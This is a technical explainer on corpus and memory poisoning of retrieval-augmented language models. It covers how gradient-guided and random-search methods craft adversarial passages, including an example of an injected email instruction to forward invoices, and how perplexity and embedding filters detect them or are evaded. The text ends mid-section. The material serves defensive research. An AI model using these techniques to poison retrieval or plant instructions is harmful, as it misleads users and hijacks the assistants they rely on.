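# Perplexity and embedding outlier detection against optimized adversarial passages

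## Retrieval, stored memory and poisoned passages

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system fetches documents when a question is asked, and a language model uses them to answer it. Google's AI Overviews and the coding tool Cursor use RAG, as do assistants that answer from a company's own files. The documents keep answers current and let a general-purpose model handle private or specialised material. However, anyone who can add text to the collection being searched gains some control over the answers. They might do this by editing a Wikipedia page, posting on a forum that the system crawls or filing a support ticket. A text that an attacker adds for this purpose is called a poisoned passage.

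Some defences try to catch poisoned passages by their statistical properties, without checking whether their claims are true. Perplexity filters flag text to which a language model assigns low probability. Embedding outlier detectors flag text whose numerical representation is unusual, and related filters flag text that is retrieved for too many different questions. All of them assume that text built to fool a search system differs measurably from ordinary text, which is plainly true for some attacks but mostly untrue for others.

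### From question to answer

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), which many later defences use as their test case, divides a RAG system into a database, a retriever and a language model. Before any question arrives, a neural network called an encoder converts every passage in the database, or corpus, into a list of numbers, its embedding. Related texts get similar embeddings, so a question about who runs a company should have an embedding close to that of a passage about its chief executive, even if the two share few words. When a user asks a question, the same encoder, or in some systems a separate one, converts this query into an embedding. The retriever scores every passage by how similar its embedding is to the query's and returns the k highest-scoring passages, the "top-k", where k is often around ten. The language model then receives the question, those k passages and a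 standing instruction, and writes the answer.

Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, compress this into two formulas, which in slightly simplified form are:

R(q, D) = the k passages Dᵢ in D with the largest σ(E(q), E(Dᵢ))

y = F(q, R(q, D), P)

Here q is the query, D the corpus, E the encoder, σ the similarity measure, F the language model, P the instruction and y the answer. The attacker controls only a handful of the Dᵢ and must influence y through both lines.

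Search systems of this kind are called dense retrievers. Older keyword methods such as BM25 score passages by the words they share with the query, and are vulnerable to different attacks. In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) added 50 passages optimized against a dense retriever to a corpus and searched it with BM25, and the attack failed on every query.

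The similarity measure is usually either the dot product or the cosine. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers (384 and 1,024 are common sizes), but three are enough to show the difference. Let the query be (1, 2, 2), passage A (2, 1, 2) and passage B (4, 0, 3). The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results:

- query and A: 1×2 + 2×1 + 2×2 = 8
- query and B: 1×4 + 2×0 + 2×3 = 10

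Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the product of the two vectors' norms, or lengths. A vector's norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which gives 3 for the query, 3 for A and 5 for B. The cosines are therefore 8/9, or 0.89, for A and 10/15, or 0.67, for B. Cosine similarity ranks A first because A's direction is closer to the query's, while the dot product ranks B first because B is longer.

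An attacker facing a dot-product retriever can also raise a passage's ranking by increasing the norm of its embedding. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, tested nine encoders and found the dot-product ones more vulnerable than those that use cosine. Many systems scale every embedding to norm 1 before storing it. Dot product and cosine then produce the same ranking, and a filter that looks for unusual norms can't detect poisoned passages because all the stored norms are equal.

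### Long-term memory

Assistants that remember past sessions mostly use the same retrieval method. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) describes the common design, in which each memory entry pairs a key (a past query) with a value (its solution). The system embeds the key, compares it with the new query by cosine similarity, and gives the language model the top-scoring entries along with the user's request.

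Stored memory differs from a document store in how text gets in, because a language model usually writes the entries and nobody uploads them. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a model reads the latest pair of messages, a summary of the conversation and ten earlier messages, and extracts the facts worth keeping. For each fact, the system fetches the ten most similar stored entries by embedding, and the model decides whether to add the fact, update an old entry, delete one or do nothing. ChatGPT has moved further from the document-store model. Its original "saved memories" held notes written during a conversation, often on request, while the newer process described in OpenAI's *Dreaming* works in the background and synthesizes a memory state from many chats.

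The text in the store may be a paraphrase of what the attacker wrote, which matters for statistical filters. The rewriting step may well turn an odd-looking string into an ordinary sentence or drop it entirely. Retrieval methods also vary. Of six memory systems listed in *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), two search by embedding similarity, one combines embeddings with BM25, and three are reached through a provider's interface that hides the method.

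### What a poisoned passage has to do

Zou and colleagues derive two conditions for a successful attack. The retrieval condition is that the retriever returns the poisoned passage for the target question. The generation condition is that the language model gives the attacker's answer when that passage is in its context.

The need for a passage to be retrieved can conflict with the need for it to supply the attacker's answer. A passage that only repeats the question is as similar to it as possible but contains no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore build each passage by joining two pieces, one to satisfy each condition. Zhong and colleagues measured how much a fixed message can reduce retrieval. Against Contriever, a freely available encoder, they used ten passages of unconstrained tokens, and at least one ranked in the top 20 for 98.1% of test queries. Fixing the opening words of each passage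 to a conspiracy claim lowered the figure to 59.6%. With a single passage, the same constraint lowered it from 84.2% to 11.7%.

Attacks on memory have an extra stage, because the system must first store the text. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured storage, retrieval and execution separately in five memory systems. The attacker hides an instruction in something the assistant reads while working, such as an email claiming that the user wants all invoices forwarded to a certain address. With plainly worded instructions, four of the systems stored some version of the text in about 98% of runs or more, and Mem0 did so in 61%. In later sessions, the memory systems retrieved it for 33% to 90% of tasks. When the text was retrieved, the assistant carried out the instruction in only about a quarter of tasks, or 14% with Mem0. In one system, Letta, automated rewording raised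 this execution rate from 24% to 64%, but raised retrieval only from 65% to 72%.

A reported "attack success rate" may measure either how often a poisoned passage was retrieved or how often it changed what the assistant said or did. Retrieval figures overstate the harm, sometimes by a factor of four or more.

### Kinds of target

The simplest target is one known question. Zou and colleagues give the example of "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" with "Tim Cook" as the planted answer. The passage needs to be close to only one point in embedding space, and other users may never see it.

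An attacker can also target a topic. Ben-Tov and Sharif consider this the realistic case because someone spreading a rumour about a public figure knows roughly what people will ask but not how they will phrase it. Their attacker collects or invents sample queries on the topic and writes a passage whose embedding is close to the average of the query embeddings. In one demonstration, a single passage reached the top ten for more than 65% of topic queries the attacker had not seen.

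The most ambitious attacks target nearly every query, and their success depends heavily on the encoder. Zhong and colleagues reached 84.2% of queries with a single passage on Contriever, but the same method with one passage reached 1% or less on the four other single-vector encoders they attacked on the same question set. They did better by sorting queries into clusters and writing one passage per cluster.

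Last, an attacker can write a passage that is retrieved only when a query contains a chosen trigger phrase. Tran and colleagues classify these as backdoor attacks. A defender who tests the store with ordinary queries won't find the passage.

A passage retrieved for nearly every query will appear in an unusually large number of result lists, which a filter can count. A passage written for one question, or for a trigger nobody has typed yet, doesn't leave this pattern. Defence research has nevertheless concentrated on fixed targets. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that 31 of 64 attack papers dealt with unknown future queries or unknown stored records, compared with 2 of 56 defence papers.

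### Where a filter can run

A filter can examine a text before storage, scan the whole store from time to time, or check the passages retrieved for each query.

Before storing a new text, the defender can examine the text, its embedding, the existing store and perhaps the rest of the same upload. The new entry has no retrieval history, so nobody knows which queries will return it or how often. The defender can test it against sample queries, but those are a guess about future traffic.

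In *Coverage Is Not Containment*, Pathak and Sharma (2026) studied an attacker who places ten documents around one target query. Each document is unremarkable by itself, but together they take nearly all of the top ten results. A classifier using only embeddings and sample queries caught 4.2% of these attacks when set to wrongly flag 1% of legitimate traffic. At the same setting, a detector with access to live queries caught all of them by looking for clusters of recent documents that very few distinct queries retrieved.

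Those figures probably overstate the contrast. The classifier separated the attacks perfectly from legitimate niche documents in their natural positions. It failed when the comparison included real same-topic batches that Pathak and Sharma had placed in the kind of position an attacker would choose. How often honest uploads land in such positions is unknown. Pathak and Sharma also note that an attacker can evade the live detector by picking a popular query, waiting until the documents are no longer recent, or sending fake queries to create demand.

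A scan of the whole store can compare all embeddings with one another and, if the operator keeps logs, use the retrieval history of older entries. It is slow on a large corpus, and a poisoned passage can influence the model's output between scans.

A check on retrieved results can use the query, the similarity scores and the competing passages, and it only has to judge a few texts, but it runs while the user waits. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) timed several filters on a desktop processor without a graphics card. Perplexity scoring with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, took about half a second per query, while an embedding outlier test took less than half a millisecond.

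Checks before storage also cause delay. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured this delay in *Bounded Provisional Visibility*. Clean documents became searchable after 6.3 seconds when the system vetted them first and within 3 milliseconds when it admitted them provisionally. Their compromise is to admit new text at once and hide it again if vetting has not finished by a deadline. When the vetting queue was backed up, the deadline cut the median number of poisoned retrievals from 34 to 7.

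### Measuring a filter

A statistical filter gives each text a suspicion score and flags everything above a threshold. Defenders commonly set the threshold using clean texts, for example at the score that only 1% of them exceed. The false-positive rate is the share of clean texts the filter flags, and the miss rate is the share of poisoned texts it lets through.

Suppose five clean passages score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8, and four poisoned passages score 5, 6, 7 and 9.

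| Flag scores above | Clean flagged | False-positive rate | Poisoned missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1 of 5 | 20% | 0 of 4 | 0% |
| 6.5 | 1 of 5 | 20% | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| 8.5 | 0 of 5 | 0% | 3 of 4 | 75% |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the filter's threshold. It is the chance that a random poisoned passage scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. The example has 20 pairs of one poisoned and one clean passage. The poisoned passages with scores of 5, 6 and 7 each rank above four clean ones, and the one with a score of 9 ranks above all five, so the AUROC is 17/20, or 0.85. It is the same for every row of the table, including the one where the filter misses three quarters of the poisoned passages.

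In practice, a filter can have a high AUROC and still miss most poisoned passages at its set threshold. Kumar and Sahaym padded poisoned medical passages to normal length with shuffled words and tested their own detector on them. The detector had an AUROC of 0.953 but missed 98.6% of the passages at the threshold fixed in advance. With the threshold reset to allow 5% false positives, it missed 32.1%.

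The tolerable false-positive rate depends on where the filter runs. One of the corpora that Zou and colleagues attacked held 2,681,468 clean passages. A full scan at a 1% rate would flag about 26,800 of them, mixed in with the five poisoned passages for a given question. Applied to ten retrieved passages, the same rate would discard about one clean passage every ten queries, which most operators could tolerate. The rate in use may also exceed the intended one. Kumar and Sahaym set one embedding outlier filter for 1% and measured 10.3% across four corpora.

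### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the encoder's weights and can calculate which changes of wording would bring a draft passage closer to the target queries. A black-box attacker does not have the weights, but papers differ on what else the attacker can do. In *PoisonedRAG* the black-box attacker cannot even query the retriever, while Kumar and Sahaym's can use the system as an ordinary customer would and learn whether a document reached the language model. Tran and colleagues add an intermediate gray-box attacker, who can get embeddings from a provider's interface but cannot see the weights. These labels do not cover whether the attacker knows the filter, and an attack designed around a known filter is called adaptive.

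An attacker could plausibly have white-box access to the encoder. Ben-Tov and Sharif note that seven of the ten best-performing encoders at the time were open source, and that one popular model, MiniLM-L6, had passed 300 million downloads by February 2025.

An attacker has to prepare passages with the encoder that the retrieval system uses. Passages that Zhong and colleagues optimized against one model worked on fewer than 0.5% of queries for a closely related model, and on none for other model families. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports a similar result on 156,777 technical documents from a network-security vendor. Attack documents prepared with a different encoder were never retrieved, while those prepared with the vendor's own encoder ranked first or second in all three scenarios. Three scenarios is very few, and the failed documents had also been written for a different corpus, so the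 encoder may not fully explain the difference.

An attacker targeting a single known question hardly needs the retriever's weights. The black-box version of PoisonedRAG puts the question itself at the front of each passage, and with five passages per question it changed the answer to 97% of the target questions in one test set. The weights are more useful when a passage has to be retrieved for many queries whose wording the attacker can't predict.

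## How gradient-guided search writes a passage and the traces it leaves

In 2023 Zhong and colleagues showed how an attacker who has the encoder's weights can write a passage that the retriever returns for many queries. The attack aims for thousands of queries the attacker has never seen, whereas earlier attacks on search edited a text to raise its rank for one query or a handful. The same paper proposed checking perplexity and embedding norm, because the passages it generated had unusual values for both.

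### The objective

The attacker starts with n sample queries and looks for a sequence of tokens (the words and word fragments in which an encoder reads text) that maximizes the average similarity:

S(a) = (1/n) × [E(q₁)·E(a) + E(q₂)·E(a) + … + E(qₙ)·E(a)]

Here a is the passage, E(a) its embedding and E(qᵢ) the embedding of the i-th query. Averaging the dot products gives the same number as taking one dot product with the average, so the formula simplifies to

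S(a) = m·E(a)

where m is the average of the query embeddings. The attacker therefore wants a text whose embedding has as large a dot product as possible with one fixed vector. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the text is grammatical, whether it is true or what else is in the corpus.

A good vector is easy to find, since any long vector in the direction of m works, but it is hard to find a text that the encoder turns into such a vector. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) puts the number of possible 30-token passages at about 10¹³⁵, which is too many to try them all.

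### Choosing the next token

Zhong and colleagues search with HotFlip, a technique that other researchers published in 2018 for attacking text classifiers. Inside the encoder, every token starts out as a vector. The gradient g at a given position is the direction in which a small change to that token's vector would raise S fastest. If the attacker replaces a token with vector e by one with vector e′, S changes by approximately

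(e′ − e)·g

Because e·g is the same for every candidate, the attacker can rank candidates by e′·g alone. Suppose g is (0.5, −0.2), the token "rookie" has the vector (0.8, 0.1) and "the" has (0.1, 0.2). "Rookie" scores 0.38 and "the" scores 0.01, so "rookie" ranks higher whether or not it fits the sentence. One matrix multiplication scores the whole vocabulary, about 30,000 tokens for common BERT-based encoders. Without this shortcut, the attacker would have to run the encoder once per token.

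The full loop is short:

1. Start from a random passage in the corpus, 50 tokens long.
2. Pick a random position in it and a batch of 64 sample queries.
3. Rank the vocabulary by e′·g and keep the top 100 tokens.
4. Run the encoder on the passage with each of the 100 in place, and keep the one that gives the highest actual similarity.
5. Repeat from step 2, for 5,000 steps in all.

Step 4 is necessary because the gradient only approximates the effect of each token swap. Su and colleagues compared the gradient's ranking with the true effects and found that it ranked the best token first only 9% of the time and in the top ten 58% of the time.

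To make several passages, the attacker groups the sample queries with the standard k-means clustering algorithm and runs the loop once per group.

### What the 2023 attack achieved

Zhong and colleagues tested the attack on Natural Questions (3,452 test questions, 2.7 million Wikipedia passages) and MS MARCO (6,980 web search queries, 8.8 million passages). The table shows the percentage of test queries for which at least one poisoned passage reached the top 20. These tests measured only retrieval and did not have a language model write answers.

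| Encoder | 1 passage: Natural Questions | 1 passage: MS MARCO | 10 passages: Natural Questions | 10 passages: MS MARCO | 50 passages: Natural Questions | 50 passages: MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2 | 75.2 | 98.1 | 92.2 | 99.4 | 98.6 |
| Contriever-MS | 0.5 | 2.4 | 52.5 | 20.9 | 80.9 | 34.9 |
| DPR-nq | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 18.8 | 13.9 |
| DPR-mul | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.6 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 16.3 |
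| ANCE | 1.0 | 0.0 | 14.7 | 2.3 | 34.3 | 11.6 |

Contriever learned from unlabelled text. The other four encoders are supervised, meaning they also learned from questions paired with the passages that answer them. With 500 passages, under 0.02% of the corpus, the attack succeeded on at least half of the Natural Questions test questions for every encoder.

The original paper's figure of 0.5% for a single passage against Contriever-MS on Natural Questions may be a misprint. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) reports 48.4% for the same attack. The other supervised encoders do seem to be much harder to attack than Contriever.

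Contriever is also unrepresentative of the encoders people use. Ben-Tov and Sharif found it unusually vulnerable among the nine encoders they tested. It was also the weakest at ordinary search on MS MARCO, scoring 21 on a 100-point measure of ranking quality, while the other eight scored between 37 and 42. Much of the literature tests attacks on Contriever, so a success rate above 90% is often due more to Contriever's weakness than to the strength of the attack.

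The passages worked well on other corpora. Zhong and colleagues took 50 passages optimized for Contriever on Natural Questions and added them to collections on other subjects. At least one passage ranked in the top 20 results for 94.1% of questions about finance and 97.2% of questions from the website Quora. The lowest figure among eight collections was 69.6%, for a set of debate arguments. An attacker can therefore prepare passages using public data, without seeing the target's documents or users' queries.

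Switching the encoder stopped the attack almost completely in both the original tests and the 2025 reproduction. Ben-Tov and Sharif's stronger attack does transfer to some encoders related to the one it was built on, such as from E5 to Arctic, which started from E5's weights. The attack also failed against BM25 keyword search. Zhong and colleagues tested the Contriever passages on BM25 and also optimized passages against it directly, which produced texts such as the word "what" repeated 50 times. Both sets failed on every query.

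Another problem affects all the numbers in the table. The loop chooses tokens, but a real attacker uploads text. The encoder splits that text into tokens by its own rules, and the result can differ from the optimized sequence. In an example from Ben-Tov and Sharif, the fragments "di", "se", "rc" and "itia" join into "disercitia", which the encoder splits into "di", "ser", "cit" and "ia".

When Ben-Tov and Sharif ran the 2023 method on Contriever and scored the passages as text, 100 passages reached the top ten for only 4.4% of MS MARCO queries. This problem doesn't explain the whole gap from 98.6%, because their test also required each passage to open with a fixed message and counted the top ten instead of the top 20. Still, the 2023 figures probably overstate what that method could do to a live system.

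### Faster searches, and searches without gradients

Ben-Tov and Sharif's own attack, GASLITE, discards any candidate whose tokens change when converted to text and back. It also averages the gradient over 50 random variants of the passage to rank tokens more reliably, and changes 20 positions per round instead of one. In the same test on Contriever, it reached 93.6% of queries. With ten passages aimed at a single topic, it reached the top ten for an average of 61% of unseen queries across all nine encoders, compared with 16% for the 2023 method. Each passage took just under an hour to generate on one consumer graphics card.

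Other work has mainly made the search faster. *Reproducing HotFlip* finds that most of the original running time went to computing gradients for every pair of query and passage, and cuts the time per passage from four hours to 15 minutes. The paper also tests an attack without sample queries. This works too, but its success depends on how many passages the attacker adds.

Su and colleagues kept HotFlip's estimate but took the best few candidates from every position, whereas HotFlip takes many from one random position. With one passage against ANCE on Natural Questions, they reached 80.9% of queries, compared with 65.7% for their own HotFlip runs. Both figures are far higher than the 1.0% in the table above, but Su and colleagues tested on a random sample of 10,000 passages instead of the full 2.7 million. A poisoned passage has far fewer competitors in a corpus that small, so their results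 are useful for comparing search methods but are weak evidence about real systems.

The gradient saves an attacker effort but isn't required. Choosing candidate tokens at random instead, and keeping whichever worked best, reached 80.2% on Contriever, against 91.1% for HotFlip. The gap was wider on ANCE, at 31.0% against 65.7%.

*Tricking Retrievers with Influential Tokens* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack built on that basis, a genetic algorithm called DIGA. It keeps a population of 100 candidate passages, splices pairs together, changes some tokens at random and favours the candidates most similar to the average query. It gives preference to distinctive words, which it finds by comparing how often a word occurs in one document with how many documents contain it. The attacker needs the encoder's embeddings but not its weights.

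Wang and colleagues attacked the GTR-base encoder with 50 passages per collection. On a medical collection, DIGA's passages reached the top 20 for 44.3% of queries and HotFlip's for 71.2%. On Natural Questions, the figures were 5.2% for DIGA and 9.6% for HotFlip. DIGA did better on a set of scientific papers, at 20.3% against 14.3%. HotFlip took six to nine times as long, even though Wang and colleagues had cut it from 5,000 steps to 500. With all 5,000 steps, it would presumably have succeeded more often and taken longer still.

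Random search now works against commercial encoders as well. *TROPT* (2026), which presents a software framework for such attacks, includes one on OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which outsiders can reach only through a paid interface. Ten passages aimed at a set of target queries in MS MARCO had a success rate of 72–76%, a range that also covers a GASLITE attack on the open encoder E5. Newer encoders derived from large language models are also vulnerable. Ben-Tov and Sharif's ten passages per topic reached 43% of unseen queries on Qwen3-Embedding and 20% on Stella. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) also reports large differences between models under HotFlip attacks.

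### Why the text is improbable

One of Zhong and colleagues' passages targets a group of basketball questions, such as what an NBA rookie is and when the player Dell Curry retired. Part of it reads "bracelet rookie russell arbitration outrageous bull mega litter bulls elk parades scanning outta". Some of these words clearly relate to basketball, since the Bulls are a team and Bill Russell was a famous player. Others have no obvious connection to it, and the words don't form grammatical phrases.

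The objective explains why. In 5,000 steps the loop visits each of the 50 positions about 100 times, each time picking the token that adds most to the similarity, so little of the original passage is likely to survive. Grammar adds very little to similarity. Wang and colleagues found that reversing the order of the words in a sentence hardly changes its similarity to the original. They also found that deleting "animal" or "fastest" from the question "Which animal is the fastest?" lowers similarity a lot, while deleting "is" or "the" lowers it only a little. Small connecting words and normal word order make a text probable to a language model, but almost nothing in the objective favors keeping them. GPT-2 could therefore distinguish ten of these passages from Wikipedia text almost perfectly.

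The objective neither rewards nor penalises fluency. Some fluent passages also score well, but the search passes them over because nothing steers it toward them. An attacker who wants readable text can add a term that rewards fluency, though this usually lowers similarity. Su and colleagues call their own output easy to filter and suggest this change. Improbable text is therefore a sign that the attacker did not expect a perplexity filter or did not bother to evade one.

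A search that doesn't use gradients can still leave this trace. GPT-2 assigned DIGA's passages somewhat higher probability than HotFlip's, but much lower probability than passages from a method designed to produce natural language.

### Why the embedding grows long

For a single query, the dot product is

E(q)·E(a) = ‖E(q)‖ × ‖E(a)‖ × cos θ

where the vertical bars denote the norm and θ is the angle between the two vectors. The attacker can't change the query, which leaves the angle and the passage's own norm. One passage cannot point in the same direction as many different queries, so once it points roughly at their average, most of the remaining gain has to come from length.

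If a retriever scores passages by dot product, a poisoned passage can gain rank by having a larger norm. Suppose two unrelated queries have embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), and every clean passage has norm 1. A clean passage that answers the first query well might score 0.9 on it. A poisoned passage of norm 1 that points halfway between the queries, at (0.71, 0.71), scores 0.71 on both, so it ranks below a clean passage like that. Doubling its norm raises both scores to 1.42, while no clean passage can score above 1. Under cosine similarity, it would still score 0.71 on both.

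The measured norms fit this account. *Reproducing HotFlip* reports a norm of 8.51 for poisoned passages and 1.69 for ordinary ones on Contriever, a fivefold difference. On Dragon+, another dot-product encoder, the norms were 70.87 and 65.65, a difference of only 8%. Encoders evidently vary in how much a strange text can increase the embedding's norm, and Ben-Tov and Sharif leave the reason as an open question. They did find that the encoders whose norms grew most were also the easiest to attack.

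Even a passage aimed at one known query can grow this way. On Contriever, GASLITE passages averaged a dot product of 3.45 with their target query, compared with 1.41 for passages that simply included the query.

When the system ranks by dot product, the objective therefore directly rewards longer embedding vectors. An attacker can penalize length, but this makes the attack less effective.

The abnormal embedding norm should disappear if the attacker instead searches for a text whose embedding is close to a real document's. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2025) describes such an attack, which uses no queries. It starts from an existing document and looks for a text with nearly the same embedding but as few of the same words as possible. The search works directly on embeddings, and a second model, trained to recover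 text from embeddings, turns the result back into words. This takes under two minutes per document. The text is still meaningless to a reader, but a language model assigns it a higher probability than text produced by HotFlip.

### Why the passage becomes a hub

A hub is an item that appears in the results of an unusually large share of queries. The single passage that reached the top 20 for 84.2% of the 3,452 Natural Questions test questions appeared in about 2,900 result lists. The average passage appears in 0.026 lists, since the 69,040 places in the top 20 are spread over 2.7 million passages. A filter that counts appearances would almost certainly detect such a hub.

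A passage that the retriever returns for most queries must appear often in results, so an attacker can't remove this trace by changing the search method, rewording the passage or adding a penalty term. But a passage becomes a hub only if the attack succeeds, and on some encoders it can't. Ben-Tov and Sharif calculated how well an attack would do if it could place 100 embeddings exactly at the centres of 100 groups of MS MARCO queries. These ideal embeddings would reach the top ten for 47% of test queries on E5, but only 1.3% on MiniLM. Both encoders use cosine similarity, so embedding length doesn't explain the difference. E5 crowds its embeddings into a narrow region, where a single point can be close to many queries, while MiniLM spreads them out.

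An attacker can also divide the target queries into groups and write a passage for each. On Contriever, fifty passages reached 99.4% of the Natural Questions test set, or about 69 queries each if every query returned only one of them. The true counts must be higher, because passages are also retrieved for queries outside their own group. When Zhong and colleagues allowed each query only the passage written for its group, success on a collection of scientific papers fell from 76.1% to 28.6%. If 500 passages evenly split half of the Natural Questions test set, each would appear for three or four queries, and some ordinary passages probably appear that often. This requires 500 runs of the search and 500 uploads, and each passage still consists of improbable text unless the attacker has dealt with that separately.

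## Perplexity filters

To score a text, a perplexity filter has a language model read it from left to right and give each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text x of t tokens, the perplexity is

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/t) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)])

A text of two tokens with probabilities 1/2 and 1/50 has a perplexity of 10, the same as if both tokens had a probability of 1/10. Some papers report the logarithm of perplexity instead, which ranks texts in the same order.

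The defender first chooses a scoring model, usually GPT-2 in work on retrieval. The defender then scores a sample of clean texts, ideally from the collection the filter will protect, and sets the threshold at a high quantile of those scores. The filter flags any text that scores above the threshold. Its only input is the text, so it can run before the text is stored.

Zhong and colleagues got their near-perfect result with GPT-2 on only ten poisoned passages. They plotted the scores but did not pick a threshold or report an error rate. A filter that misses a quarter of such passages would still catch all ten nearly 6% of the time.

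A larger test in *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) supports them. The paper made 1,000 poisoned passages for each of three question sets. Each passage had 30 tokens chosen by HotFlip followed by a fluent false paragraph, so it might begin "dade approved sweaters none cheerleading champaign". A GPT-2 perplexity filter with a threshold of 200 removed at least 99.6% of the poisoned passages that reached the top ten.

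### Choosing the threshold

Many papers fix the perplexity threshold in advance. Kim and colleagues chose 200 because earlier work had found no HotFlip passage on MS MARCO with a perplexity below 1,000. *CPA-RAG* (2025) tests its poisoning attack against a filter with a threshold of 100. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) studied prompts typed into chatbots and got the best results with a threshold of 997. All three used GPT-2, yet their thresholds differ by up to a factor of ten.

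A threshold taken from clean texts suits the collection better, but it depends on the few texts with the highest perplexity in the sample. With 1,000 clean passages and a target of 1% false positives, only ten passages score above the threshold. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild et al., 2023) used the highest score in its sample as the threshold, so a single text determined it.

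A perplexity filter can flag ordinary text when its threshold was set on a different kind of text. Jain and colleagues used a set of harmful requests written in plain English and chose the threshold so that none of the requests exceeded it. When they ran the filter on ordinary instructions from another dataset, it flagged 6.3% of them on average.

A few clean texts in any large collection have very high perplexity, so a threshold that removes almost no clean text has to sit above most of them. *Someone Hid It* (2026) describes an attack that edits existing documents in collections of about 50,000. The edits raised every document's perplexity, but most edited documents still scored below the 100 highest-scoring originals, and none scored above the very highest. The paper concludes that perplexity detection doesn't work against the attack. However, removing 100 originals out of 50,000 is a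 false-positive rate of only 0.2%. A defender who accepted 1% would remove about 500 originals and might catch considerably more of the edited documents.

### Why clean text scores high

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a particular model, and plenty of legitimate text scores high. Alon and Kamfonas scored about 175,000 ordinary prompts from seven sources. High scores were common among single words and short phrases, particularly those with non-English words, mathematics, program code, misspellings or odd symbols. Some ordinary prompts had ten times the perplexity of the attacks.

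Short texts score high because the model has little context for its predictions. In a long article about a company, the company's name is improbable the first time and easy to predict afterwards, while a one-line note contains only the first mention. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives GPT-2 scores for three very short sentences:

| Text | Perplexity |
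|---|---|
| This film is good | 137 |
| This film is bad | 237 |
| This film is goodd | 1,045 |

A threshold of 100 would flag all three. One-word messages such as "ok" and "yes" had no defined perplexity in Alon and Kamfonas's data, because the model had no earlier token to predict them from.

This matters most for stored memory, where an entry is often a single sentence containing a person's name, a drug, a file path or an address, all of which are hard to predict from the preceding words. A threshold set on encyclopedia passages would probably flag a large share of these entries. Tables cause a similar problem in document stores, since one cell rarely helps predict the next.

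Perplexity also depends on subject matter. *Semantic Chameleon* puts typical GPT-2 perplexity at 20–40 for web text and 50–80 for technical documentation, though it gives no source for these ranges. If they are roughly right, a perplexity of 47 would be slightly high for web text but low for technical documentation. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026), ordinary financial texts had higher perplexity than the attack documents written to blend in with them, and a filter that flagged high perplexity missed every attack.

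An operator could set a separate threshold for each kind of text, such as prose, code and tables. The attacker would then have a reason to make a passage look like whichever kind has the most lenient threshold.

Changing the scoring model shifts every score. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, clean passages from one question set had an average perplexity of 13.3 under Llama-2-7B, a much larger model than GPT-2. This is well below the usual GPT-2 range for web text. The comparison is loose because the texts differ, but a threshold chosen for one model can't be reused with another. Models also differ in which texts they score as unusual. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), which uses perplexity to detect machine-written text, found that GPT-2 gives weaker and less stable estimates than the newer GPT-Neo on languages other than English. Replacing GPT-Neo with GPT-2 raised the detector's false-positive rate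 by 6.1 percentage points.

To handle short texts, Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier, a set of decision trees, on each prompt's perplexity and token count. The attacks they studied are fairly long because they add a long string of gibberish to a complete request, while many of the ordinary prompts with huge perplexity are very short. The classifier scored 94.2% on a measure that combines precision and detection rate but gives more weight to detection, compared with 87.2% for a plain perplexity threshold of 1,000. It caught 355 of the 359 machine-generated attacks in the test set but missed all 23 attacks written by people.

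Length would probably help less against poisoned passages, which don't need to be long. Zhong and colleagues varied the length of 50 passages aimed at Contriever-MS. Passages of 20 tokens reached the top 20 for 81.6% of queries, about the same as passages of 50 tokens, and passages of 10 tokens did so for 63.5%. A classifier that has learned to tolerate strange short texts could therefore let these through too.

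### Dilution and windowed scoring

Perplexity averages over the whole text, so a long stretch of normal writing can hide a short stretch of gibberish. Take a passage of 100 tokens in which 90 have a probability of 0.05 and ten, all next to one another, have a probability of 0.00001. The average negative log-probability is

0.9 × ln(20) + 0.1 × ln(100,000) = 2.70 + 1.15 = 3.85

and exp(3.85) is about 47. The result depends heavily on which part of the passage the filter scores:

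| Part scored | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| The 90 natural tokens alone | 20 |
| The whole passage | 47 |
| A 50-token half containing all ten improbable tokens | 110 |
| A 10-token window containing five of them | 1,414 |
| A 10-token window containing all ten | 100,000 |

The example holds the probabilities of the natural tokens fixed. In a real passage, gibberish would also make the next few natural tokens harder to predict, so the overall perplexity would probably be somewhat higher than 47.

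*LatentBreak* (2025) describes real attacks on chatbots in which a string of about 25 improbable tokens follows a template of about 500. The string has little effect on the average. With the probabilities from the example above, it would raise perplexity only from 20 to 30.

The usual remedy, proposed by Jain and colleagues, is to split the text into short windows, score each one and flag the text if any score exceeds the threshold. The threshold has to be set from the highest-scoring windows of clean texts, because window scores differ from full-text scores. With ten-token windows, this filter caught essentially every 20-token attack string made without regard to fluency, as did the full-text filter. The best window length depends on the length of the gibberish, which the defender doesn't know. Ten tokens was the best compromise for strings of 5, 10 and 20 tokens that the attacker had also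 optimized for low perplexity.

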